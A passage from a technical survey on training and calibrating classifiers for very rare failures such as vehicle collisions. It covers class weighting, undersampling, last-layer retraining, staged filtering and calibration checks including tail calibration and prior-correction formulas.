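They proved that, in a linear model with many more dimensions than examples, the error on a balanced test set shrinks towards zero as the data grow if the weight is close to the cube of the imbalance ratio. Under the same conditions, ordinary cross-entropy, weighted or not, has an error of at least 12.5% if the imbalance is severe enough. The cube is needed because the frequent class's share of the gradient shrinks only with the cube root of the weight.

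The tests used 5,000 images of cats and 500 of dogs, and a small set of celebrity photographs with four groups ranging from 1,446 images down to 33. When training continued after the models reached 100% accuracy on the training data, the weighted polynomial loss beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9 percentage points. Raising the weights to a higher power helped further. Dropping cats until the classes matched and then using ordinary cross-entropy was also a strong baseline. On the cats and dogs, a loss that combines score offsets with class-dependent temperatures beat the polynomial loss by 2 points, but only after a long search for good settings.

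The data in these tests are far less imbalanced than collision data. If ordinary examples outnumber collisions 9,999 to 1, cubing that ratio gives a weight of about a trillion. Even at an imbalance of 10 to 1, Wang and colleagues raised the weights only to the power 1.5, the highest that kept training stable. They also measured accuracy on balanced test sets, where a false-alarm rate too high for a fleet to handle barely lowers the score.

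Undersampling keeps its effect in large networks because it changes which examples lie closest to the boundary. In Mor and Carmon's idealised model, without a separate intercept, the boundary depends on the sum of each class's feature vectors. When safe windows far outnumber collisions, the random noise in the safe sum outweighs the signal from the collisions. For a rare class of 100 examples with a signal strength of 1 in their units, the formula for ordinary cross-entropy gives an error of 46% on that class when the other class has 999,900 examples, and practically zero when it has 100. Well-tuned margin adjustment removes the problem without discarding data, and dropping data never helps when it is used.

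### Learning order and early stopping

Weights do change the path that training takes, and Zhao and Thrampoulidis studied why that helps. They used 220 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of two others. They trained a small network on these images with ordinary cross-entropy and again with inverse-frequency weights.

Without weights, the network could tell the two frequent digits apart by step 40, frequent digits from rare ones by step 150, and the two rare digits from each other only at step 183. With weights, it learned all three distinctions at about the same pace, by step 70. On new images, accuracy for the rare digits also began to rise much earlier. The timing depended on which digits were rare, since 0 and 1 are easier to tell apart than 2 and 3, but with weights the network learned the rare digits faster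 in every combination tested.

To explain this, they replaced the network with a two-layer linear model and the cross-entropy with a squared error. In that model, the time needed to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to a number that measures how strongly the distinction shows up in the table of training labels. Distinctions between frequent classes show up more strongly because more examples carry them. For an imbalance ratio R, the gap between learning the first distinction and the last, as a multiple of the time for the first, is

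√R − 1

without weights. With square-root weights, the gap is at most √2 − 1, or about 0.41, for any R. At R = 9,999, the last distinction would take 100 times as long as the first without weights and at most 1.41 times as long with them.

Weights therefore help if training stops early, but training for long enough gives the same result without them. However, the experiment is tiny, and the formula requires several classes. A plain collision predictor has only one frequent class and one rare class, so it has a single distinction to learn and weights cannot change the order of learning. The theory is more useful for a model that must also distinguish rear-end collisions from collisions with pedestrians.

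Early stopping is also harder when failures are rare, because the stopping point is usually chosen by checking the model on held-out data, which then contains few failures. Wang and colleagues kept the version of the network with the best weighted accuracy on held-out data, and this improved results with both of their losses. If a fleet holds out 20 of its 100 collisions, an estimated recall of 95% has a standard error of about five percentage points, so the choice of stopping point would depend partly on chance.

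### Retraining only the last layer

Another approach keeps the weights' effect by applying them only when retraining the network's last layer, which turns its internal features into a score. An engineer first trains the whole network normally, then freezes all the other layers and retrains the last one on fresh data with weights. The last layer has few parameters, so it often can't fit every example, and the weights then affect its final parameters.

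Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, worked out the best weight for this step. They assumed bell-shaped feature distributions and a squared-error loss, and they minimised the error on whichever class does worse. Let d be the number of features that feed the last layer, n the number of retraining examples and π the rare class's share. The best weight on the rare class is

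w = (1 − π)/π + ((1 − π)/π − 1) × δ / (2π − δ), where δ = d/n

The first term is the usual inverse-frequency weight. The second grows as the amount of data shrinks relative to the number of features. The formula holds only when δ is below 2π, that is, when d is less than twice the number of failures. Beyond that point, no weight can make the two error rates equal, and the error on the rare class stays higher.

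With a million retraining windows and 100 collisions, the limit is 200 features. The formula gives a weight of about 11,100 for 20 features, about 20,000 (twice the usual weight) for 100 features, and about 200,000 for 190 features. A typical last layer has hundreds or thousands of inputs, which would often exceed this limit. But Stromberg and colleagues found that two or three combinations of these inputs captured 99% of the variation in their networks, and they used this smaller number as d.

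The formulas also show that undersampling increases error. With 100 features, 100 collisions and a signal strength of 2 in the formulas' units, the best weight gives an error of about 4.6% on each class. Dropping safe windows until the classes are the same size gives about 9.1%. The two methods have similar error rates only when data are plentiful.

Their experiments used images in which one class made up 21% or 9% of the data, and retraining sets as small as 20 images. The adjusted weight did better than the usual one on the smallest sets. With 1,000 images of faces, neither weight gave the best balance, which they attributed to differences between the retraining and test images or to a network that generalised poorly. None of the experiments had an imbalance above about 10 to 1.

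### Filtering out the easy cases

Very few methods target imbalances above 10,000 to 1. Bai and colleagues, whose lunar-lander model was described earlier, remove the easy non-failures in stages so that the data are less imbalanced at each stage.

The first stage learns to rank. It takes a pair of examples, a failure and a non-failure, and trains a model r to give the failure a higher value:

loss = −ln σ(r(failure) − r(non-failure)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

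Each pair contains one failure and one non-failure, so the classes are balanced in training. A dataset of 100 failures and 999,900 non-failures would give about 100 million pairs. The model then discards every example whose value falls below a threshold, which the designers set low enough to keep nearly all the failures. The paper describes this stage as unsupervised, although forming the pairs requires labels.

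The second stage trains a classifier on all the failures and only those non-failures that passed the filter. The classifier has two branches. One is trained on equal numbers of failures and non-failures with focal loss, and the other on the classes at their natural frequencies with cross-entropy. A mixing parameter combines the two branches' features and losses. The final layer rescales each class's weight vector to the same length, so that larger weights don't favour either class.

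The third stage retrains only the last layers, using only episodes that ended in a failure. It uses dense reinforcement learning, the method from the previous section for training aggressive background cars. The target output is 1 at the failure. At any earlier step, it is a discount factor times the highest output available at the next step.

| Result | Lander: failures identified | Lander: non-failures identified | Lander: false alarms per failure | Walker: failures identified | Walker: non-failures identified | Walker: false alarms per failure |
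|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After ranking | 99.27% | 95.02% | 627 | 87.60% | 79.35% | 3,220 |
| After the classifier | 99.13% | 98.41% | 200 | 90.12% | 88.72% | 1,760 |
| After fine-tuning | 99.18% | 99.06% | 118 | 93.09% | 91.66% | 1,300 |

The walker is a two-legged simulated robot that has to cross stumps and pits without falling, and its training data had an imbalance of about 15,600 to 1. The false-alarm counts are calculated from the percentages, assuming that failures are as rare as in the training data. Each stage reduces false alarms, and on the lander the number of failures identified barely changes. On the walker, more than a thousand false alarms per failure remain after the last stage.

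Two of the walker's numbers are hard to interpret. A strict filter that loses 12.4% of the failures at the first stage can't identify 93.09% of them overall, so the later percentages must combine the stages in some other way. The paper also reports that fine-tuning raised the AUC from 0.6752 to 0.7163, but if this were the usual AUC over all the cases, the final row of the table would imply a value of at least 0.85. The figure may be the area under the precision-recall curve, or it may cover only the cases that passed the filter. For the lander, the reported figure rose from 0.9612 to 0.9853.

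The paper announces ablation studies, which remove one component at a time to see what each contributes, but it reports only stage-by-stage percentages and a set of curves. The curves compare the full method with class-balanced sampling, the original two-branch classifier and a method that trains the features and the final classifier separately. The full method does better than all three, and both the filter and the fine-tuning improve the curves. The two branches, focal loss and rescaled final layer are not tested separately, so their individual contributions are unknown.

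The third stage's output may also not be a reliable failure probability. Every episode used in this stage ends in failure, so the target for a state mostly reflects how many steps remain before the crash. With a discount factor of 0.99, a state ten steps before the crash would have a target of at least about 0.90, even if most similar states end safely. Fine-tuning only the last layers may limit this bias, but the results measure only how well the model separates failures from non-failures, not whether a predicted 1% chance of failure is accurate.

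Both tasks are simple simulations from Gym, a collection of practice problems for reinforcement learning. The simulator directly supplies the lander's state as 11 numbers per time step, and the model sees the current step and the ten before it. A dashcam clip, by contrast, contains millions of pixel values, and the model has to work out from them where the other cars are. Bai and colleagues leave for future work how extreme an imbalance their method can handle.

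## Checking whether predicted failure probabilities are right

To check whether a predicted 1% is accurate, an engineer collects many cases that scored about 1% and counts how many ended in failure. A reliability diagram repeats this check over the whole range of scores. The engineer sorts the cases into bins by predicted probability and, for each bin, plots

observed frequency = failures in the bin / cases in the bin

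against the bin's average prediction. For a calibrated model, the points lie close to the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means that the model overstates the risk in that bin, and a point above it means that the model understates it.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its size:

ECE = sum over bins of (cases in the bin / all cases) × |observed frequency − average prediction|

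*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) uses the standard version, which has ten bins of equal width.

This version checks very little when failures are rare, because its lowest bin, from 0 to 10%, holds nearly every driving window. The ECE then mostly compares the average prediction with the overall failure frequency, which is 0.0001 here. A program that outputs zero for all of the million windows has an ECE of 0.0001. A model that overstates every risk tenfold has an average prediction of 0.001 and an ECE of 0.0009. The program that never warns anyone therefore scores nine times better, even though dividing the other model's outputs by ten would make them correct.

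Errors can also cancel within a bin. In the earlier example, 20 of the 100 collisions happen in foggy windows. Suppose a model predicts a probability of 0 for every foggy window and 0.0101% for every clear one. Its average prediction equals the base rate, so its ECE is 0, even though it predicts no risk in fog.

### Scores and ratios

Three other measures are common. With y = 1 for a failure and y = 0 otherwise, they are

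Brier score = average of (p − y)²

log score = average of −ln(probability given to what happened)

observed-to-expected ratio = number of failures / sum of the predicted probabilities

The log score is the cross-entropy loss from training, calculated on held-out cases. Lower is better for both scores. Both are proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the true probability. An observed-to-expected ratio above 1 means that the model understates the risk overall.

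The table applies these measures to five ways of scoring the million windows.

| Output | ECE | Brier score × 1,000,000 | Log score × 1,000,000 | Observed / expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: 0.2% in fog, 0.008% in clear air | 0 | 99.95 | 978 | 1 |
| Base rate (0.01%) everywhere | 0 | 99.99 | 1,021 | 1 |
| 0 in fog, 0.0101% in clear air | 0 | 99.99 | infinite | 1 |
| 0 everywhere | 0.0001 | 100.00 | infinite | 100 / 0 |
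| Ten times the correct risk | 0.0009 | 103.72 | 1,650 | 0.1 |

The Brier score hardly separates the rows. It splits into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared distance between prediction and observed frequency. Resolution is the average squared distance between each bin's observed frequency and the base rate π, so it measures how well the model separates risky cases from safe ones. Uncertainty is π(1 − π), which no model can change. In the first row, uncertainty is about 2,700 times as large as resolution.

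*MIRROR* (2026) shows the same effect in a model that reads chest X-rays for 14 conditions. The model's average Brier score was 0.0453, and its ECE was 0.018. Predicting each condition's base rate for every image would give a Brier score of 0.0472, so the model's score was only about 4% better.

A Brier score is hard to judge without the base rate π, so researchers usually convert it to a skill score, 1 − Brier score / [π(1 − π)], which is 0 for a program that always predicts π and 1 for perfect predictions. In *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, Rafe and Das (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that reads police crash reports and gives a probability for each of a fixed set of questions, such as whether a driver was using a phone. Measured against human readers' answers, which were "yes" in about 2.7% of cases, Jev had a Brier score of 0.0045 and a skill score of 0.83.

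The log score does better in the table. It is infinite for the model that outputs 0 in fog, an error that neither the ECE nor the observed-to-expected ratio detects. It is also about 4% lower for the correct model than for the base rate, while the Brier score differs by only 0.04%. But a single failure at an output of exactly zero makes the log score infinite, however good or bad the model's other predictions are.

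The calibration intercept a and slope b come from a logistic regression of the outcomes on the model's own scores:

ln(odds of failure) = a + b × ln(p / (1 − p))

A calibrated model has intercept a = 0 and slope b = 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are not extreme enough. A model that overstates every small risk tenfold has an intercept of about −2.3 (−ln 10) and a slope of about 1.

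Rafe and Das found an intercept of −0.82 and a slope of 1.63 for Jev. If that line holds across the range, a score of 90% corresponds to an actual probability of about 94%, a score of 50% to about 31%, and a score of 1% to about 0.025%. The average prediction was 4.8%, while the actual rate was 2.7%. Jev still ranked the reports well, so its scores are useful for choosing which reports to read first, but adding them up to count crashes would give about 1.8 times the actual number.

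The slope may not exist if the scores separate failures from non-failures almost perfectly. For this reason, Rafe and Das could not report a slope for 10 of their 16 questions.

### Bins for very small probabilities

In *Making Heads and Tails of Models with Marginal Calibration for Sparse Tagsets*, Kranzlein, Liu and Schneider (2021) study software that labels each word in a sentence with one of several hundred tags. More than 98% of the scores were below 0.0001, so bins of equal width would put almost all of them in the lowest bin. They recommend bins with equal numbers of cases instead. They also drop scores below a threshold, because the many near-zero scores have little error and hide the errors in the rest.

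Dropping low scores would be a mistake for collisions. A threshold of 0.0001 would remove all of the correct model's scores for clear-air windows, where 80 of the 100 collisions happen.

When failures are very rare, equal-count bins also tend to contain too few of them to check calibration reliably. Kranzlein and colleagues cite a recommendation of 200 cases per bin, but 200 driving windows contain 0.02 collisions on average. If there were 100 bins of 10,000 windows each, with similar risk in all of them, each bin would contain one collision on average, and chance alone would make the actual count differ from one by 0.74 on average. A perfectly calibrated model would then have an ECE of about 0.00007, which is close to the 0.0001 of the program that always outputs zero.

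Logarithmic bins, such as 0.001% to 0.01% and 0.01% to 0.1%, separate small risks from tiny ones. In the fog example, they put clear and foggy windows in different bins. The engineer can then calculate the ratio of observed to expected collisions in each bin, rather than the difference between them. The model that overstates every risk tenfold has a ratio of 0.1 in both bins. The model that outputs 0 in fog has a ratio of 0.8 in clear air, and 20 collisions among the windows it gave zero risk. Windows with an output of exactly zero need their own bin because zero has no logarithm.

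A ratio from a bin with few failures is unreliable, so each ratio needs an interval. Rafe and Das drew their reliability diagrams on logarithmic axes, with an interval for each plotted frequency.

### How much data a check needs

The standard exact interval for x failures in n independent cases is the Clopper–Pearson interval. For 95% confidence its limits are

lower = the 2.5% point of the beta distribution with parameters x and n − x + 1

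upper = the 97.5% point of the beta distribution with parameters x + 1 and n − x

Suppose a bin has 10,000 cases with a predicted risk of 0.001, so it should contain about 10 failures. If it contains exactly 10, the interval for the true risk runs from 0.00048 to 0.00184. The prediction could therefore be twice the true risk, or little more than half of it, even though it matches the observed failure rate exactly.

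The same bin does not detect errors reliably. If the true risk is 0.002, the expected number of failures is 20, and the interval excludes the predicted 0.001 only when at least 18 occur. The check would therefore miss this twofold understatement about 30% of the time.

With k observed failures, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate extends roughly 1.96/√k of the estimate on either side. Narrowing this to 20% takes about 100 failures, and narrowing it to 10% takes about 400. Expecting 100 failures requires 100,000 cases at a predicted risk of 0.001 and a million at 0.0001.

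With the fleet's entire record of 100 collisions, the engineer can therefore check the overall observed-to-expected ratio to within about 20%. If the engineer splits the collisions among bins, each bin's ratio is much less certain. The check also has to use collisions that the model did not train on. If the engineer holds out 20 of the 100, the true expected count could be anywhere from 12 to 31.

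Many bins will contain no failures at all, but that still gives an upper limit on the risk. If the true risk is p, the chance of n safe cases in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

p = −ln(0.05) / n, approximately 3/n

so the one-sided 95% upper limit is about 3/n. Ten thousand windows without a collision show only that the risk is probably below 0.0003, three times the base rate. It takes 30,000 to get the limit down to 0.0001. A car would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show, at this confidence, that it at least matches the human rate of one per 100 million.

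These calculations assume that the cases are independent, but consecutive windows from one drive are not. If a driver is drunk, many windows in a row are risky, so the data contain less information than the number of windows suggests. Rafe and Das had a similar problem because one crash report supplied up to 16 answers, so they resampled whole reports instead of individual answers when they calculated intervals.

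They also chose more reports from the middle of the score range than a random sample would contain, then weighted the human judgments to correct for this. An engineer who checks calibration on a test set with extra collisions has to weight the results too. Weighting reduces precision, so the 2,416 judgments in their test carried about as much information as 1,265 unweighted ones.

### Statistical tests for sparse data

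A goodness-of-fit test asks whether the gap between predictions and outcomes is larger than chance would produce. The classic one is Pearson's chi-square test. For groups of n cases with o observed and e expected failures, its statistic is

X² = sum over groups of (o − e)² / (e(1 − e/n))

The test compares X² with a chi-square distribution, which is a good approximation only if each group has enough expected failures and non-failures. Ebrahim (2026) explains in *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* that the approximation fails for models with continuous inputs such as age or weight, because almost every case has its own combination of inputs and so forms a group of one. Ebrahim calls such data sparse, whether or not failures are rare.

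Driving data are sparse in this sense, and failures are rare. Suppose an engineer treats each of the million windows as its own group, and the model outputs the correct probability of 0.0001 for each. Every collision adds 9,999 to X², and the safe windows add about 100 in total. With 100 collisions, X² is 1,000,000, the value expected for a calibrated model. With 101, it is about 1,010,000, which exceeds the 5% cut-off of about 1,002,000. The test would therefore reject this calibrated model about 47% of the time instead of 5%.

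Ebrahim compared about 30 tests in simulations. Five, including the Osius–Rojek test and the GiViTI calibration test, detected bad models well without rejecting too many good ones. On a real dataset about low birth weight, many of the tests did not give valid conclusions. Ebrahim recommends combining several tests with a careful look at a calibration plot.

Spiegelhalter's statistic, which Rafe and Das also calculated, needs no groups:

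z = sum of (y − p)(1 − 2p) / √(sum of (1 − 2p)² p(1 − p))

For a calibrated model, z approximately follows a standard normal distribution if the cases are independent and enough failures are expected. When every p is tiny, the factor 1 − 2p is nearly 1, so z is approximately (observed − expected) / √expected. The model that overstates every risk tenfold has a z of about −28, but the model that outputs 0 in fog has a z of about 0 and passes. For rare failures, this test therefore adds almost nothing to the overall observed-to-expected ratio beyond a measure of its uncertainty.

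### Probabilities reported to two decimals

Some models can't be calibrated on rare events because of how they report their outputs. Jev returned probabilities in steps of 0.01, and in 2.4 million answers it never returned zero. Let δ be the smallest positive value that a model can report, and w₀ the share of cases to which it gives exactly zero. Its average prediction is then at least δ(1 − w₀). Rafe and Das prove that, if this is larger than the base rate π,

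ECE ≥ δ(1 − w₀) − π

With δ = 0.01, w₀ = 0 and a base rate of 0.0001, the ECE is at least 0.0099, and the average prediction is at least 100 times the base rate. The lowest possible output is 1%, so a car that brakes when the predicted risk is above 0.1% would brake in every window.

A model that can also output zero would have to do so for at least 99% of the windows, and none of those could precede a collision.

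Rafe and Das could compare nine questions with fields in the police database, and four of these had a base rate below 1% there. For these four, the limit on the ECE from rounding was between 0.0046 and 0.0057, while the measured ECE was between about 0.020 and 0.046, so rounding explains less than a third of the error. The effect was clearest for predicting whether a report mentions a pregnancy. Jev gave a probability above 50% to 0.12% of reports, but its average probability was 1.18%, and 80% of that average came from reports with the lowest possible output.

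### Forecasts of a whole distribution

Some models forecast a whole distribution instead of one probability, such as the distribution of tomorrow's rainfall or of the smallest gap to the car ahead. People who care about extremes want to check these forecasts on the cases where an extreme happened.

Checking a forecast only on the days that turned out to be extreme is biased. Suppose the forecast for every day is an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 mm of rain, and it is exactly right. About 5% of days will have more than 30 mm, and the average on those days will be 40 mm. Someone who compares the forecast mean with the rainfall on only those days will conclude that the forecast was four times too low.

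Scoring predictions only on cases where the failure happened also gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate. If an engineer scores collision predictions only on the 100 windows that preceded collisions, a program that outputs 99% for every window has a log score of 0.01 (lower is better), while the correct model has 8.8. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues named this the forecaster's dilemma in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015). *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) notes that such a forecaster is not penalised for false alarms, because nobody evaluates the forecast when the extreme event does not occur. Choosing windows by something known in advance, such as fog, does not cause this bias.

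Scoring every case with a proper score avoids the dilemma but barely tests the tail. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, describe a theorem by Brehmer and Strokorb that, for any proper score, some forecast with the wrong tail has an expected score as close as you like to that of the true distribution. Very extreme outcomes are so rare that errors about them barely affect the average. Allen and colleagues prove that using several scores together does not solve the problem.

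### Tail calibration

Allen and colleagues instead check calibration directly above a high threshold t. For case i, let Fᵢ(t) be the predicted probability that the outcome is at most t, so the predicted probability of exceeding t is 1 − Fᵢ(t). They check two things, beginning with how often outcomes exceed the threshold:

occurrence ratio = number of cases with yᵢ > t / sum over all cases of (1 − Fᵢ(t))

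This is the observed-to-expected ratio for the event "above t". The sum in the denominator covers every case, including those where nothing extreme happened, so a forecaster who overstates the risk gets a ratio below 1.

They also check how far outcomes exceed the threshold. For each case above t, they calculate

zᵢ = (Fᵢ(yᵢ) − Fᵢ(t)) / (1 − Fᵢ(t))

which is the share of the forecast's own tail beyond t that lies below the actual outcome. In the rain example, with t = 30 mm and an actual rainfall of 37 mm, z is about 0.5, so the outcome was near the middle of the forecast's tail. If the forecast tail has the right shape, the z values spread evenly between 0 and 1.

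A single formula combines the checks. For every u between 0 and 1,

(number of cases with yᵢ > t and zᵢ ≤ u) / (sum over all cases of (1 − Fᵢ(t)))

should be close to u. Formally, a forecast is tail calibrated if this ratio approaches u as t rises towards the largest possible outcome.

Both parts are necessary. A fixed forecast that makes every extreme five times too likely can still have the right shape beyond t, so its z values would look fine. A forecast can also predict the right number of extremes on average but be wrong about which days are dangerous, and then it underestimates how severe the extremes are.

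The usual check of a distribution forecast is whether the values Fᵢ(yᵢ) are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which statisticians call probabilistic calibration. Allen and colleagues give an example of a forecast that passes this check but is badly wrong in the tail. The true outcome is always evenly distributed between 0 and 1, and the forecaster flips a coin each day. If the coin lands heads, the forecast puts half its probability between 0 and 1 and half between 1 and 2. If it lands tails, the forecast puts half between 0 and 1 and half between −1 and 0.

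F(y) is spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 on heads days and between 0.5 and 1 on tails days, so overall it is spread evenly between 0 and 1. But the true chance of an outcome above 0.99 is 1%, while the forecasts put it at 50.5% on heads days and 0.5% on tails days, an average of 25.5%. The occurrence ratio, which is the true chance divided by that average, is about 0.04. The errors on the two kinds of day cancel when we check whether F(y) is spread evenly, but they don't cancel in the tail.

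A stricter kind of calibration does guarantee that forecasts are calibrated in the tail. It requires that, among cases given the same forecast, the outcomes follow the forecast distribution. Allen and colleagues note that this is hard to check in practice.

A forecast can be tail calibrated without being informative. For example, a forecast that gives the long-run distribution of rainfall every day is tail calibrated, but it doesn't distinguish stormy days from dry ones. Calculating the ratios separately for different conditions, such as fog and clear air, can reveal this problem.

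Their applied case was rain in central Europe, with 81,548 one-day-ahead forecasts for 112 weather stations in 2017 and 2018. The forecasts came from 51 simulations by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They compared the raw forecasts with a smoothed version and two statistically corrected versions, one based on a logistic distribution and one on a generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution, a family designed for extremes. The thresholds were 5, 10 and 15 mm, and about 0.5% of past measurements exceeded 15 mm.

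The raw forecasts were badly calibrated in the tail and became worse as the threshold rose. The logistic correction improved overall calibration, but its tail was too light, so it underestimated heavy rain. The GEV correction did well both overall and in the tail. Yet the logistic version was about 1% better on the continuous ranked probability score, a standard proper score that adds up Brier scores over all thresholds. Choosing by that score alone would have selected the version that was unreliable for heavy rain.

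The GEV version did not pass every formal test. At 5, 10 and 15 mm, its p-values were 0.00, 0.01 and 0.83 for the shape of the tail, and 0.59, 0.13 and 0.04 for the number of exceedances. At 10 and 15 mm, every other version had p-values near zero on both tests. The tests assume independent cases, but one storm can reach many stations, so the p-values are probably too low for all the versions.

Since then, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) has applied these checks to record-breaking heat, and *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) has built them into training. Collisions would be a harder test because they are about 50 times rarer than rain above 15 mm, which still occurs about 400 times in the rain data.

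### A score for very small estimates

When the true probability is known, researchers can judge estimation methods against it. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared methods for estimating how often a small language model gives one particular token (a word or part of a word) the highest score. The probabilities lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Some methods often returned zero, which makes measures based on the logarithm or reciprocal of the estimate infinite.

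Their score, the shifted-power Bregman loss, compares an estimate p with the true probability q:

loss = ∫ from q to p of (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when p is 0. The exponent α sets how much more an underestimate is penalised than an overestimate by the same factor. Each loss is multiplied by q^(α − 2) before averaging, so that equal relative errors get about equal weight at every level of rarity. An optional extra factor of q^(−γ) gives more weight to the rarest events.

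The effect of α is easiest to see with ε = 0. The table gives the loss, multiplied by q^(α − 2), for an estimate ten times too high and one ten times too low.

| α | Equivalent score | Ten times too high | Ten times too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Squared error (halved) | 40.5 | 0.405 |
| 1 | Log score, approximately | 6.70 | 1.40 |
| 1.5 | None | 2.96 | 2.96 |
| 2 | Itakura–Saito loss | 1.40 | 6.70 |
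| 3 | None | 0.405 | 40.5 |

For tiny probabilities, the Brier score and the log score both penalise a tenfold overestimate more than a tenfold underestimate. An engineer who worries more about missed failures than false alarms would want underestimates to be penalised more, and any α above 1.5 does this. Parulekar and Liu suggest 1.5 for neutral comparisons of methods, 1.7 to 2.2 for routine product safety, and 3 to 6 for audits of catastrophic risks.

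The choice of α can change which method performs best. At α = 1.5, a method that the two authors developed had the lowest loss on two of three small language models and tied on the third. At α = 2, an older method that tends to overestimate did better.

The loss for an estimate of zero depends largely on the constant ε. At α = 2, it is q/ε − ln(1 + q/ε), where q is the true probability. With the ε that Parulekar and Liu used, about 3.3 × 10⁻¹³, the loss is about 3,000 when q is one in a billion and about 3 million when q is one in a million, so a few zeros can dominate the average. Parulekar and Liu report that their ranking of methods stayed the same when they varied ε over four orders of magnitude.

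The score is for benchmarks because its weighting requires the true probability, which is unknown for a fleet with 100 recorded collisions. Even in the benchmark, the "true" probabilities are estimates from about 4.3 billion random inputs. An event with a probability of one in a billion would occur about four times in that sample, giving its estimated probability a relative standard error of about 48%.

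## Correcting probabilities after rebalancing

A model trained on weighted or resampled data will usually fail the checks in the previous section, because rebalancing raises its predicted failure probabilities. If rebalancing had its theoretical effect, we know the size of the distortion in advance and can correct it with a one-line calculation.

### How weighting changes the odds

Take all the windows of some kind, with a true collision risk of p, and let q be the model's output for them. If a collision counts w times as much as a safe window, the average weighted cross-entropy is

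−wp ln(q) − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

Setting its derivative with respect to q to zero gives the output formula from the section on weighting, which is simpler in terms of odds:

q / (1 − q) = w × p / (1 − p)

The ratio p/(1 − p) is the odds of a failure, so weighting multiplies the odds by w. A window with a true risk of 0.001 has odds of 1 to 999. With w = 9,999 the learned odds are about 10 to 1, which is an output of about 0.91. Solving for p recovers the true risk:

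p = q / (q + w(1 − q))

Without this step, the outputs can't be used as probabilities. In the fog example, the model would output about 95% for foggy windows and 45% for clear ones, and the million outputs would add up to about 450,000 expected collisions instead of 100. The ranking of the windows stays the same because every score rises by the same amount, ln(w).

After rebalancing, high risks end up very close together. A true risk of 1% becomes 0.990, 10% becomes 0.9991 and 50% becomes 0.9999. If the software rounds its outputs to two decimals, 10% and 50% both become 1.00, and no formula can recover the difference.

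Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, tested the inverse formula on 112,120 chest X-rays, of which fewer than 2% showed pneumonia. They trained the same 121-layer network with pneumonia cases weighted 1, 9 and 99 times as heavily as the others. Before correction, only the unweighted scores matched the observed pneumonia rates. After correction, the points for all three weights lay close to the diagonal of the reliability diagram, though this evidence is a plot with ten bins per weight, not a measured error.

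They stopped training early and averaged each image's score over 80 networks, which they say probably explains why the corrected scores were calibrated. They also state that the formula works if and only if the scores are "loss-calibrated", meaning that moving all the cases that share a score to any other score would not lower the weighted loss.

Undersampling has a matching formula, which Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and colleagues published in *Calibrating Probability with Undersampling for Unbalanced Classification* (2015). If the engineer keeps a random share k of the non-failures, the odds in the training data are 1/k times the true odds, so

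p = kq / (kq + 1 − q)

If training keeps one safe window in 100, an output of 50% corresponds to a true risk of about 1%. Keeping 100 of the 999,900 safe windows gives 1/k = 9,999, where k is the fraction kept, and the formula is then the same as the one for class weights.

The windows that make up the share k have to be chosen at random. If the engineer instead drops every window that shows an empty road, the risk in the remaining windows hasn't changed, and the formula would make the outputs far too low.

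### When the formulas fail

Both formulas assume that rebalancing shifted the model's scores by the full expected amount. As the section on weighting explained, a large network that can fit every training example may learn almost the same scores with or without weights. Suppose such a network is trained with a weight of 9,999 and still outputs 0.001 for a window whose true risk is 0.001. The formula would change that correct estimate to one in ten million.

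Results from ten clinical datasets can be used to check how often the assumption holds. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) trained models for 605,842 patients on the original data and again after balancing the classes by oversampling, undersampling or SMOTE. Events made up between 1.9% and 34.9% of cases. If a model absorbs the full shift, its calibration intercept should be about −ln(R), where R is the imbalance ratio. The "predicted" column below gives this value, calculated from the class shares.

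| Task and model | Original data | Predicted after balancing | Oversampling | Undersampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 0.05 | −2.08 | −2.08 | −2.12 | −2.05 |
| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | −0.09 | −1.82 | −1.71 | −1.83 | −1.47 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost | −0.20 | −3.18 | −3.27 | −3.42 | −1.81 |
| Death within 48 hours in intensive care, gradient boosting | −0.05 | −3.03 | −0.91 | −3.16 | −0.36 |

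(Gradient boosting adds up many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of those before it. XGBoost is a popular version.)

For logistic regression, the theory is almost exact. Undersampling also produces about the predicted shift in all four rows. Oversampling does not produce the predicted shift in the intensive-care model, where an output of 50% corresponds to a true risk of about 29% but the formula would convert it to 4.6%. The trees probably memorised the repeated deaths instead of raising the predicted risk for similar patients.

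The study's result for logistic regression on cardiovascular death is harder to interpret. The intercept is −3.30 even on the original data, about what balancing would cause, so that pipeline may already have included some form of weighting.

Dividing all the odds by the same number can't remove the error that overfitting causes. An overfitted model gives scores that are too extreme in both directions, so its calibration slope is below 1, and the division doesn't change that slope.

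SMOTE adds synthetic failures, which changes what failures look like as well as how common they are. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* tested the prior-correction formula on gradient-boosting models trained after SMOTE. The mean ECE rose from 0.090 to 0.096, and on one dataset it more than doubled, from 0.035 to 0.082. The paper hypothesises that the synthetic cases caused these increases.

The simpler explanation is that these models' probabilities had barely shifted. Across the five datasets, SMOTE raised the ECE of gradient boosting only from 0.082 to 0.089. If the predicted odds had risen by the full imbalance ratio, the error would have been much larger, so the formula probably corrected for a distortion that was mostly absent.

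### Fitting the correction to data

An engineer who doesn't trust the formula can estimate the correction from held-out cases. Platt scaling fits a logistic regression of the outcomes on the model's score s:

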